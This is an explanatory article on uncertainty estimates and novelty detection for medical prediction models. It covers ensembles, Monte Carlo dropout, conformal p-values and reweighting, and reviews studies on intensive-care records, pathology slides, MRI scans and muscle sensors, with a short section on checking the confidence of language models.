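An uncertainty estimate describes how confident the model is in its prediction, whereas a novelty score compares the patient with other patients and ignores the prediction. In *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020) say that predictions should be more accurate when the estimated uncertainty is low, and that the uncertainty should be higher for patients unlike those in the training data. A method can be good at finding likely errors among familiar patients and still fail to flag unfamiliar ones, which probably explains much of the disagreement between published results.

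### The predicted probability as a measure of uncertainty

The estimate that takes the least compute is the maximum predicted probability, which is the probability a model gives to the most likely outcome. Model A gives the one-lung patient a 10% risk of deteriorating, so its maximum probability is 90%, for staying stable. Model B's maximum probability is 99%, for deteriorating. If a model is calibrated for patients like this one, its maximum probability is the chance that the most likely outcome will happen.

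A common alternative is entropy, measured in bits:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit at a risk of 50% and falls to 0 as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. It is 0.47 bits for A's prediction and 0.08 for B's. For a yes-or-no outcome, entropy and maximum probability rank patients by uncertainty in the same order. By either measure, B's prediction looks much more certain than A's, although B's training data are less relevant to this patient.

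A single probability also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A prediction of 50% can mean that half of such patients deteriorate, or that the training data included too few of them to estimate their risk. *Know Your Limits* cites evidence that a single network's output is not enough to separate the two.

If only 5% of patients on a ward deteriorate, few will have a predicted risk above 50%, so the patients nearest to 50%, where entropy is highest, are mostly those at highest risk. A hospital that withheld the highest-entropy predictions would therefore tend to withhold them for its sickest patients.

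### Ensembles and the two parts of their uncertainty

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of its members' predictions. The reasoning is that the members' predictions have to match where the data determine the answer but can differ elsewhere. Meijerink and colleagues used five networks. Kompa and colleagues applied similar reasoning to a thousand logistic regressions, but varied the training sample instead of the starting weights.

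The average prediction doesn't show whether the members agree. Suppose four members predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for one patient, and all four predict 0.5 for another. Both averages are 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Subtracting the members' own average entropy tells the two patients apart:

$$I=H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\right)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

Here $M$ is the number of members and $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$. A prediction of 0.1 or 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so $I$ is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the patient with split predictions. For the patient with four predictions of 0.5, $I$ is 1 − 1 = 0.

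The quantity $I$, called mutual information, measures how much, on average, learning the patient's outcome would reveal about which member to trust. If the patient with split predictions deteriorates, the members that predicted 0.9 become more credible. But if all four members predicted 0.5, neither outcome favours any of them. Researchers usually treat mutual information as the epistemic part of the uncertainty and the subtracted average as the aleatoric part.

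Mutual information can understate disagreement about low risks, which are the most common on a ward. If the members predict 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09, their highest estimate is nine times their lowest, but the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. In log-odds, the gap between 0.01 and 0.09 is 2.3, about half the gap of 4.4 between 0.1 and 0.9. The spread in log-odds is therefore also worth reporting for low risks.

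A more serious limitation is that mutual information only measures disagreement among the networks the developers trained. If every network learned from the same images that a white lung usually means a collapsed lung, they will all assign the one-lung patient a high risk. The mutual information will then be close to zero, even though no training image showed a patient like this one.

### Monte Carlo dropout

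Training five networks can take a lot of computation, and Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training to reduce overfitting, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction. Researchers run the same patient's data through the network perhaps 30 to 100 times, average the predictions, and use their standard deviation or mutual information as the measure of uncertainty.

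The justification comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about a model's weights as a probability distribution. Calculating that distribution exactly is impractical for a large network, but under certain assumptions each pass with random dropout can be treated as a sample from an approximation of it.

However, the spread also depends on how often units switch off. Consider a model that adds up weighted inputs $w_ix_i$ to get the log-odds. If each input drops out with probability $r$, and the model rescales the remaining inputs to keep the average unchanged, the variance of the log-odds is

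$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_i (w_ix_i)^2.$$

Raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the standard deviation if the weights stay the same. The number of training patients affects the standard deviation only through the weights. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points is therefore not a margin of error in the usual sense, and a developer needs to check what values are normal for each network.

### Gaussian processes and evidential networks

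A Gaussian process predicts a new patient's outcome from the outcomes of similar training patients, and its uncertainty grows as the similarity falls. The variance at a new point $x$ is

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k_x,$$

where $k$ is a measure of similarity, $k_x$ lists the new patient's similarity to each training patient, $K$ holds the training patients' similarities to each other, $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise in the outcomes, and $I$ here is the identity matrix. With one training patient, no noise and a similarity of $e^{-d^2/2}$ at distance $d$, this simplifies to $1-e^{-d^2}$. The variance is 0 at the training patient, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3.

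Far from all the training data, a Gaussian process's prediction returns to what the developers assumed at the start, such as the base rate. For a yes-or-no outcome, a Gaussian process needs an extra approximation to turn its result into a probability, but it can keep this useful behaviour. Similarly, the radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues studied become uncertain far from the data because each of their terms shrinks with distance from a training point.

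The main drawback of Gaussian processes is the amount of computation they need. The standard calculation requires a matrix with one row and one column per training patient, so 15,000 patients require 225 million entries, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of patients. Ulmer and colleagues tried Gaussian processes on intensive-care records but could not scale them to the full dataset, and the models did not reach useful solutions on subsets.

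An evidential network tries to report its uncertainty in a single pass. For each of $C$ possible outcomes it returns an amount of evidence $e_c\ge 0$. Adding 1 to each gives $\alpha_c=e_c+1$, and then

$$p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j\alpha_j},\qquad \text{vacuity}=\frac{C}{\sum_j\alpha_j}.$$

With no evidence for either of two outcomes, both probabilities are 0.5 and the vacuity is 1. Evidence of 8 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with a vacuity of 0.2. Evidence of 89 and 9 gives the same probabilities with a vacuity of 0.02, so the same predicted risk can be based on different amounts of evidence.

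The word "evidence" is misleading, though, because the amounts are learned outputs, not counts of similar training patients. Like any other output of the network, they can be large for a patient unlike anyone in the training data.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

One extreme value can make a model almost certain, as the mistyped temperature of 390 showed, and using an ensemble doesn't necessarily help. Suppose three members compute the log-odds as $0.6z$, $0.8z$ and $1.0z$, and someone mistypes a measurement $z$ of 2 as 20. At $z=2$ their log-odds are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so they predict 77%, 83% and 88%. At $z=20$ their log-odds are 12, 16 and 20, so they all predict more than 99.999%. The log-odds are now ten times as far apart, but the probabilities are almost identical. Comparing the members' log-odds instead of their probabilities would reveal the disagreement.

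The theorem by Hein and colleagues rests on the same arithmetic. Let $v_1$ and $v_0$ be the slopes of a ReLU network's scores for two outcomes in the last region that an input $x$ enters as we multiply it by a growing number $t$. In that region, the difference between the scores is

$$f_1(tx)-f_0(tx)=t\,(v_1-v_0)^\top x+(a_1-a_0),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_0$ are constants. One probability therefore approaches 1 unless $(v_1-v_0)^\top x$ happens to be zero. Besides unbounded inputs, the theorem requires that no two outcomes have identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and doubt that a normally trained network would ever violate it.

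*Know Your Limits* lets a single input grow and keeps the others fixed, which is more like a data-entry error than scaling all the inputs together, as other work did. Its argument assumes that every input affects every outcome's score in the relevant region. As the input grows, each network's prediction settles at a fixed value, so the variance, entropy and mutual information also settle, whether they come from an ensemble or from a method that samples a network's weights.

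The uncertainty can also settle at a high level. If half the members have positive slopes far from the data and half have negative ones, their predictions approach 1 and 0, and the mutual information approaches 1 bit. An ensemble can therefore catch an extreme value if its members happen to extrapolate in opposite directions, but developers can't rely on them to do so.

Training can reduce the problem for images. Hein and colleagues made noise images half of each training batch and penalized the network for being confident about them. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the point where the network was most confident and penalized that too. This reduced confidence on noise and on some unrelated photo datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. But noise is far-OOD, so the result is weak evidence that the method would reduce confidence on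 a chest image that is ordinary except for an unfamiliar operation.

### The negative result on medical records

Meijerink and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the MIMIC-IV intensive-care database. Their models predicted death in hospital, as in the intensive-care benchmark. Ensembles were best at giving low uncertainty to accurate predictions but poor at flagging unfamiliar patients. An autoencoder was better at flagging those patients.

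Later in 2020, Ulmer and colleagues produced the first clear negative result across a wide range of methods. They used 21,139 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, with 588 inputs per stay. The methods included single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, three kinds of ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a distribution for each weight. For comparison, they also trained an autoencoder and a simple density model. They tested all of these on three kinds of unfamiliar data:

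- **Patient groups left out of training.** They defined these groups by ethnicity, sex, type of admission (planned or emergency) or diagnosis (kidney failure, epilepsy, complicated hypertension or thyroid disease). In MIMIC-III, newborns were another group.
- **Patients from the other database.**
- **Corrupted values.** They multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and repeated this for 100 inputs.

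Most uncertainty estimates got worse at detecting corrupted values as the error grew. Their AUROCs fell far below 0.5, meaning the models were more confident about impossible values than about ordinary ones. None of the methods reliably recognized any patient group except newborns, who differed most from the training patients. The autoencoder and the density model failed less badly on the remaining groups, and they were the best methods for recognizing patients from the other database.

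The models were barely better than chance at flagging emergency admissions, and their AUROC for predicting death among these patients was 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most models on the general test set. If a hospital started using such a model on emergency patients, the predictions would get worse without any clear rise in uncertainty.

Bayes-by-Backprop and the anchored ensemble did comparatively well on corrupted values. Both also did well at recognizing eICU patients when trained on MIMIC-III, but not at recognizing MIMIC-III patients when trained on eICU. But Bayes-by-Backprop had an AUROC for mortality of only 0.63 in MIMIC-III and 0.61 in eICU, so its uncertainty may have come from fitting the data badly. The anchored ensemble, which pulls each network's weights towards a different random point to encourage the networks to differ, predicted mortality nearly as well as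 the standard ensemble, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83 compared with 0.85.

The mathematical argument in *Know Your Limits* and the later intensive-care benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues mostly support these findings.

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) reports a more favourable result, using Monte Carlo dropout on Mexican COVID-19 records. The classifier learned from successive quarterly batches, and the uncertainty threshold for each training period was that period's 95th percentile. Patients above the threshold accounted for most of the prediction errors, and performance on the rest changed little over time. This shows that uncertainty can find likely errors as a population changes. Ulmer and colleagues asked whether it could recognize patients from a group the model had never seen, so the two results don't conflict.

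### Successes and failures on tissue slides

In *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*, Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) used Monte Carlo dropout in a network that distinguishes follicular lymphoma from a benign condition that looks similar. On familiar slides, wrong predictions tended to have higher uncertainty. At two of the image resolutions, removing the most uncertain 10% of slides let the network detect every lymphoma with about 2% false alarms.

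They then trained networks only on slides from their own centre and tested them on slides from elsewhere. The AUROC was 1.0 on their own slides but between 0.63 and 0.69 on the external ones. A threshold on the dropout variance rejected at most 10% of the internal predictions and more than 50% of the external ones. But the external predictions that passed the threshold were no more accurate than the external predictions as a whole. The hospital could therefore use the threshold to detect that something was wrong with this set of slides, but not to decide which predictions were safe to use.

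Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, had much better results distinguishing the two main types of lung cancer. They divided each slide into small tiles, ran each tile through the network 30 times with dropout, and used the standard deviation of the 30 outputs as the tile's uncertainty. After discarding uncertain tiles, they averaged the uncertainty of the rest to decide whether the whole slide was high-confidence. They set the tile and slide thresholds using only the training data.

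On an external collection of 416 patients, a standard model was 85.3% accurate, while the high-confidence predictions of the model with dropout were 97.5% accurate. The comparison somewhat favors the dropout model, because it could skip the hard cases while the standard model had to classify everyone. Even so, a hospital would want an uncertainty threshold to identify more accurate predictions in this way. The slides from Mayo Clinic showed the same pattern, with 94.1% accuracy for the standard model and 100% for the dropout model's high-confidence predictions.

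The two slide studies probably differ because their models had learned different things. Dolezal and colleagues trained on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which gathered samples from many institutions, and digitally standardized the stain colours. Their standard model still had an AUROC of 0.93 on the external collection, so most of what it had learned still applied there, and uncertainty could identify slides that looked ambiguous. The single-centre lymphoma networks had apparently learned details of how one laboratory prepared its slides. When those details changed, even confident predictions were based on the wrong features. Syrykh and colleagues report that training on slides from several centres solved the problem.

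Dolezal and colleagues also tested the model on 4,015 slides of cancers other than the two types it could predict. The model marked 78.5% of them as low-confidence and confidently assigned the other 862 to one of those two types. A hospital that relied on uncertainty alone would therefore miss about one in five of these unfamiliar diagnoses.

Their method gave no benefit when one type of cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data. The largest of these experiments had only 26 slides of the rarer type, so the cause may have been the small number of slides rather than the imbalance. Either explanation is relevant to a model that predicts deterioration on a ward with a 5% event rate.

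### A prostate scan and a muscle sensor

van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, studied a network that outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum on MRI scans. They ran each scan through the network 50 times with dropout. On familiar scans, at least 70% of the wrongly classified pixels had an entropy above 0.10, while at least 97% of the correctly classified ones had an entropy of 0.05 or less. Clinicians could use such a map to see which parts of an outline to check, although the edges of organs nearly always look uncertain.

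To test the network on unfamiliar data, they used scans of ten healthy volunteers taken with a different MRI technique. The average overlap between the network's outline and an expert's fell from 86% to 65% for the prostate and from 95% to 78% for the bladder. Mutual information, averaged over each scan, perfectly separated the volunteers' scans from the patients'.

This is encouraging, but ten scans are very few. Even if a threshold set in advance had caught all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of such scans in the long run (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Van Lente and colleagues also note that the volunteers differed from the patients in anatomy as well as scan type, and that they tested only one kind of unfamiliar data. The change of technique altered the contrast of the whole image, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect a subtle difference.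 Averaging the many predictions within each scan may also have helped, and a model that returns a single risk can't do this.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition*, Aydoğan and Cantürk (2026) recorded the electrical activity of one forearm muscle in 83 people and trained models to recognize five hand positions, including rest. For each person, they tested a model trained on the other 82. The table shows the accuracy on all of a person's recordings, the accuracy on the half with the lowest uncertainty, and the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

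| Uncertainty estimate | Accuracy, all recordings | Accuracy, most certain half | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability of one network | 51.1% | 68.3% | 0.024 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.3% | 68.3% | 0.163 |
| Deep ensemble of three networks | 51.3% | 68.1% | 0.133 |
| Evidential network | 51.0% | 39.5% | 0.341 |

Dropout and the ensemble did not improve on the simplest method on this task, and both made the calibration worse. The evidential network assigned high confidence to almost all its predictions, and the half with the highest confidence were less accurate than its predictions overall. Aydoğan and Cantürk suggest that, with only nine input features, the network could satisfy its training objective by producing large amounts of evidence for every position. They cite other researchers who have recently questioned whether evidential networks measure epistemic uncertainty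 reliably.

Even the improvement from 51% to 68% is less useful than it looks, because with dropout the most certain half included 97.5% of the recordings at rest, which the model classified almost perfectly. Accuracy on the other four positions rose only from 39.5% to 46.5%. Similarly, a ward model could seem very accurate on its most confident predictions only because nearly all of those patients were obviously well. Developers should report results separately for patients who later deteriorated.

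The same method helped little on a second dataset of 40 people. Average uncertainty was about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it had almost no correlation with the model's accuracy for each person. Keeping only the half of the recordings with the most certain predictions raised accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, from 34.1%.

Aydoğan and Cantürk attribute this to the change of dataset, but their methods section describes testing each person in the second dataset with a model trained on the others in that dataset. The cause may therefore have been a weak signal, since the sensor was not placed over the same muscle. A change of dataset and a weak signal both produce high entropy, so entropy can't show which was the cause. High entropy was appropriate for a model that was wrong about two-thirds of the time, but if entropy is equally high for everyone, a threshold can only accept or reject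 nearly everyone.

### Using the estimates for one patient

For a model of ward deterioration, developers should start with the maximum probability, because it requires no extra computation, and check whether an ensemble of about five networks improves on it. If it does, they should record the spread in log-odds as well as the mutual information. Monte Carlo dropout is a reasonable substitute for the ensemble when the network already uses dropout and training several copies would take too much computation. The evidence here gives little reason to choose an evidential network.

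Suppose the hospital retrains Model B five times, and the copies give the one-lung patient risks of 98.5%, 99%, 99%, 99% and 99.5%. The copies agree closely, so the mutual information is less than 0.001 bits. This agreement does not show that the prediction is secure, because all five copies were trained on the same images, none of which showed a missing lung. It is also no reason to dismiss the novelty score, which was higher than for 990 of 1,000 ordinary images. If the copies' risks had instead ranged from 40% to 99%, the hospital would have had a second reason to doubt B.

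### Language models in clinical decisions

A language model can read a patient's notes and answer a clinical question, such as what is causing the patient's breathlessness. The companies that build the leading models generally don't publish their full training data, so a hospital has no reference patients from which to compute a novelty score and can't find out whether the model was trained on many similar cases.

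A partial substitute is to collect past cases on which staff have checked the model's answers, and measure how far a new case is from those. This shows whether the new case resembles cases on which the hospital has tested the model, which is arguably more useful to know than whether it resembles the training data.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the answers can vary. Someone first has to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "pulmonary embolism" and "a blood clot in the lung". If six of ten answers are a blood clot, three are pneumonia and one is a collapsed lung, the entropy is

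$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6+0.3\log_2 0.3+0.1\log_2 0.1)\approx1.3\text{ bits},$$

compared with 0 if all ten agree. The result depends on how much randomness the settings allow. With none, the answers will be nearly identical however weak the basis for them is.

Repeated answers from one language model are also more like repeated draws from a single network's predicted probabilities than like an ensemble. They show how the model spreads its probability over possible answers, but not whether a different model trained on the same text would give the same answers. If the one-lung patient's notes mention a white left lung but not the operation, the model might answer "collapsed lung" all ten times. Rewording the question or reordering the notes is a useful further check, because a sound answer shouldn't depend on either.

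Staff can also prompt the model for a confidence level. The reply is more generated text, so "90% sure" doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. But the hospital can check this as it would any other predicted probability. If the model gave "90% sure" on 200 past cases and was right on 150 of them, its accuracy at that level was 75%, and staff should read "90% sure" as roughly a 75% chance of being right. The hospital needs to repeat the check when the supplier updates the model.

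A language model can also abstain if its instructions allow it to reply "I don't know". To test this, a hospital needs questions that can be answered from the notes and questions that can't, for instance because someone has deleted the essential test result. The hospital should count both confident answers to unanswerable questions and unnecessary refusals, since a model could avoid the first error by refusing every question. None of the studies of records, slides, scans and muscle signals described above tested language models, so their error rates can't be used to predict how often a language model would abstain.

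## Setting the threshold and testing the check

Staff cannot tell from a raw novelty score alone when to act. For example, a squared Mahalanobis distance of 40 may be typical with 40 variables but extreme with two. Ranking each score against the scores of ordinary patients puts every detector on the same scale and lets the hospital decide in advance how many false flags it will accept.

### From a score to a p-value

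The hospital first sets aside $n$ calibration patients. These are in-distribution patients whose records nobody used to train the prediction model or the detector. It scores them and the new patient in the same way, then computes the conformal p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration patients who score at least as high as the new one}}{n+1}$$

If 2 of 99 calibration patients score at least as high as a new patient, $p=(2+1)/(99+1)=0.03$, so a hospital with a threshold of 0.05 flags the new patient. For the one-lung patient, 10 of 1,000 ordinary images scored at least as high, so $p=11/1001\approx0.011$. The hospital would flag the image at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.01.

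The guarantee requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the top five. In general, for any threshold $\alpha$,

$$P(p\le\alpha)\le\alpha.$$

This bounds the false-flag rate whatever the score and whatever the shape of the data, unlike the chi-squared probabilities for the Mahalanobis distance.

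The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a threshold of 0.05 needs at least 19 calibration patients and a threshold of 0.01 needs at least 99. More are better, because the 5% false-flag rate is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. The long-run rate for one particular set will usually be between 2% and 10% with 99 patients, and between 3.7% and 6.4% with 999.

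Exchangeability is easy to break by accident. The Amsterdam intensive-care data that Zadorozhny and colleagues used have one row per day of a stay, with 58,142 rows from 15,753 patients. Fifty days from one long-stay patient are much less informative than single days from fifty patients, so a hospital with similar data should split them by patient and avoid counting each row as a separate patient. Calibration patients from five years ago may also be a poor match for today's ordinary patients.

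False flags also add up across checks. If the ward scores each patient once a day at a threshold of 0.05, up to 25% of ordinary patients could get at least one flag during a five-day stay. Separate checks on Model A's and Model B's inputs could together flag up to 10% of ordinary patients. Using a threshold of 0.025 for each check would lower that limit to 5%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound limits false flags but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch OOD patients. A detector that gave every patient a random score would satisfy the bound and catch 5% of OOD patients.

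The bound is also an average over all ordinary patients, so the false flags may fall mostly on one group. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that if one outcome is rare in the training data, a detector can mistake new patients with that outcome for OOD. In their data, 4.9% of patients died or returned to intensive care within a week of discharge. A detector could flag all of these patients and almost nobody else, and still have a false-flag rate of about 5%. Developers should therefore report the false-flag rate separately for patients with and without the outcome.

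They can fix the problem for groups that staff can identify at admission by comparing each new patient only with calibration patients from the same group. A burns patient, for instance, can get a p-value based only on the burns patients in the calibration set. They can't do this for groups defined by outcome, because nobody knows the new patient's outcome yet.

### Prediction sets

A conformal prediction set uses the same ranking to list the outcomes that remain plausible for a patient. For each calibration patient, the hospital computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the patient's actual outcome. With 99 calibration patients and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest of these values. If the cut-off is 0.92, a new patient's set includes every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 8%.

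Model A gives the one-lung patient a 10% risk of deteriorating, so its prediction set contains both "deteriorates" and "stays stable". If Model B has the same cut-off, its 99% risk gives a set with only "deteriorates". B's set looks more informative, but the calibration images included nobody with one lung.

For exchangeable patients, at least 95% of the sets contain the true outcome. Statisticians call this share the coverage of the sets, but for a system that can abstain, coverage means the share of patients who get a prediction.

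The 95% figure can be misleading when an outcome is rare. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, a method that always gives the set "stable" is right for 95% of patients but misses every deterioration. It is better to set the cut-off for deterioration using only calibration patients who deteriorated. At this event rate, finding 99 of them takes about 2,000 patients.

Distribution shift can also make the 95% coverage figure wrong. Suppose 90% of the calibration patients are routine cases, whose prediction sets contain the true outcome 98% of the time, and 10% are complex cases, whose sets contain it 68% of the time. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%. At a second hospital, where half the patients are complex cases, coverage falls to 83%, even though patients with the same inputs have the same risk at both hospitals.

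Reweighting corrects for this by giving each calibration patient a weight $w(x)$, which is how common such patients are at the new hospital divided by how common they are in the calibration set. In this example, routine cases get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and complex cases get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The p-value becomes

$$p=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s}w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)},$$

where $s$ is the new patient's score for a possible outcome and the $s_i$ are the calibration scores. The set keeps every outcome with a p-value above 0.05. If the weights are right, at least 95% of the sets at the second hospital will again contain the true outcome. The cost is precision, because a few patients now count for a lot. With 900 routine and 100 complex cases, the weighted calibration set is only about as informative as 360 equally weighted patients.

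Reweighting only corrects for a change in the mix of patients. If patients with the same inputs now have a different risk, the old outcomes are misleading whatever their weights. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of patient who is absent from the calibration set, since it has no such patients to weight more heavily.

Reweighting the hospital's reference patients to match a new population would be counterproductive for novelty flags, because the check would then flag only about 5% of that population, however different it was from the training data.

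### How many flags are right

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false flags when OOD patients are rare. If 2% of 10,000 patients are OOD, and the detector catches 60% of them and falsely flags 5% of the rest, it correctly flags 120 patients and falsely flags 490.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| In-distribution | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

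Only 120 of the 610 flags are correct, so a flag raises the chance that a patient is OOD from 2% to 20%. The absence of a flag lowers it from 2% to 0.9%. If the 10,000 patients arrive over a year, staff will see about twelve flags a week, two or three of them correct.

A stricter threshold produces fewer flags to check but misses more OOD patients. At a false-flag rate of 1%, the detector might catch 40% of OOD patients. It would produce 178 flags, 45% of them correct, and miss 120 OOD patients instead of 80. The better choice depends on how long it takes to check a flag and how much harm a missed patient could suffer.

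Published figures often come from data in which unusual cases are much more common than in routine use. *Anomaly detection as a tool for identifying cases of interest* compared an autoencoder's flags with the cause of death in 3,342 post-mortem toxicology cases, about 22% of which were intoxications. The autoencoder flagged 59.3% of the intoxications and 9.1% of the other deaths, so 64.6% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of cases were intoxications and the error rates stayed the same, about 12% of the flags would be correct.

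### Building test groups

To measure how many OOD patients a detector catches, developers need patients they know are OOD. Zadorozhny and colleagues describe two ways to find them. The easier way is to use patients the developers already excluded from the training data, since one trained detector can score every excluded group. If there are too few of these patients, developers can withhold other groups from the training data one at a time, training a new detector for each.

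They tested the check on excluded patients and a new disease, and they suggest also testing it on data from other hospitals and data with corrupted values. Data from later years would also be useful because care changes over time.

| Test group | How to build it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld diagnosis | Remove everyone with the diagnosis and retrain the detector | Patients with the diagnosis missing from their records stay in the training data |
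| Age band | Train on one band and test on another | Patients on either side of the cut-off may be nearly identical |
| Excluded treatment | Score patients whom the developers excluded because of a treatment, such as ventilation | The same patient may move in and out of the group |
| Other hospital | Leave out one hospital at a time | The detector may recognize how the hospital records data, not how its patients differ |
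| Later years | Train on data up to a certain date and test on later patients | Several things may have changed at once |
| Corrupted values | Multiply a value by 10 or 100, or change its unit | Multiplying a zero changes nothing |

Zadorozhny and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts death or readmission after discharge from intensive care. They treated patients on their last day in intensive care as in-distribution, so patients further from discharge should have been more clearly out-of-distribution. For five of the six detectors, the AUROC rose with time to discharge. Some detectors could also identify patients on ventilators, although none of the variables directly recorded ventilation.

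The normalizing flow had an AUROC above 0.90 for COVID-19 patients, compared with just over 0.70 for the autoencoders. The flow was much less reliable in the later intensive-care benchmark, so hospitals should test detectors on their own data instead of relying on a published ranking.

Small test groups give very imprecise results. The COVID-19 test had 130 confirmed cases, but two of the groups of patients who had died had only four and six people. If a detector flags 12 patients in a group of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 36% to 81%. Developers who use the test groups to choose between detectors should set aside at least one group for the final test, because the chosen detector's results on the other groups will be somewhat too favourable.

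### Checking whether predictions are worse

A detector could flag all these groups and still be of little use if the prediction model works well for them. Developers therefore also need to compare the prediction errors of flagged and unflagged patients once their outcomes are known.

The Brier score is convenient for comparing flagged and unflagged patients because the overall score is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by size. If the unflagged 90% of patients have a score of 0.030 and the flagged 10% have a score of 0.080, the overall score is 0.035, which hides how poor the predictions are for the smaller group. The AUROC can't be split this way.

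However, a higher Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that the model predicts worse for the flagged patients. If everyone in a group has the same risk $q$ and the model predicts it exactly, the expected score is $q(1-q)$. This is 0.029 at a risk of 3% and 0.074 at 8%, so a higher-risk group can have a higher score even if its predictions are perfect. Developers should also compare predicted and observed event rates in each group, and check whether the model does better than predicting the group's average risk for every patient in it.

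### The heart-valve study

*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison to interpret external validation, which means testing a model on patients from somewhere else. If the model does worse there, it may be faulty, or the new patients may differ from those it was designed for.

Researchers usually measure the difference between the development and external data with a membership model, often a logistic regression that predicts which dataset a patient came from. Its AUROC measures how easy the two datasets are to tell apart, and its predicted probability serves as a similarity score for each patient. Because the model learns what separates the datasets, this score doesn't necessarily show how typical a patient is of either one.

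Suppose a variable $x$ has an average of 0 in the development data and 2 in external data of the same size, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The log-odds of belonging to the development data are then $2-2x$. A patient at $x=-10$ is ten standard deviations from the development average, but the membership model gives them a probability of almost 1 of belonging to the development data.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues used an autoencoder's reconstruction error instead. An autoencoder needs only the development data, so developers can train it once and send it to other hospitals without sharing patient records. Azizmalayeri and colleagues advise training it on different patients from those used to fit the prediction model.

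The study used a Dutch registry of 23,418 patients at 16 centres who had a narrowed aortic valve replaced through a catheter between 2013 and 2023. It analysed the 10,693 patients at the five largest centres, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days. Azizmalayeri and colleagues held out each centre in turn and trained a logistic regression on 80% of the patients from the other four, keeping the remaining 20% for internal validation. They then examined the held-out centre in three ways.

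When Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 were held out, the model did worse than in internal validation. Weighting each hospital's patients to resemble the development data reduced or removed the gap at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so much of the apparent failure there came from the mix of patients. Someone who saw only the unweighted result for Hospital 4 might have rejected a model that was still suitable for the hospitals that developed it.

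Weighting closed little of the mortality gap between Hospital 5 and the other four hospitals. Mortality was 2.7% at Hospital 5 and 3.4% at the others, and weighting raised Hospital 5's figure only to 2.8%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same recorded characteristics may have had a different risk at Hospital 5, which weighting on those characteristics can't correct.

They next divided each hospital's patients into ten equal groups by similarity to the development data. Errors tended to rise as similarity fell, and at Hospital 4 they rose sharply in the least similar tenth.

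Azizmalayeri and colleagues labelled patients as out-of-distribution (OOD) if their novelty score was above the 90th percentile of scores in the development data. The Brier score was markedly worse in the OOD group at all five hospitals. At Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, this group was a substantial share of the patients, and the researchers recommend adapting the model before using it. At Hospitals 2 and 3, the group was relatively small, so they consider it reasonable to use the model unchanged as long as a detector flags these patients.

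The result at all five hospitals is good evidence that the novelty score identifies patients with larger errors. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity causes those errors, because unfamiliar patients may also be sicker, and the Brier score rises with the event rate. AUROC also differed between the two groups, which makes it less likely that the event rate explains the whole difference in error.

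The number of deaths is also small. Hospital 4 had about 78 deaths among 2,005 patients, so a tenth of its patients would include about eight at the hospital's average rate. The sharp rise in the last group could therefore depend on a few people.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that no clear boundary separates similar from dissimilar patients, and that weighting works poorly if some kinds of development patients are rare or absent at the external hospital. They tested only a simple autoencoder, which may do badly with small or very mixed samples. The study was also retrospective and covered one procedure in one country, so it doesn't show whether flagging dissimilar patients would have improved their care.

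### Intensive care and falls

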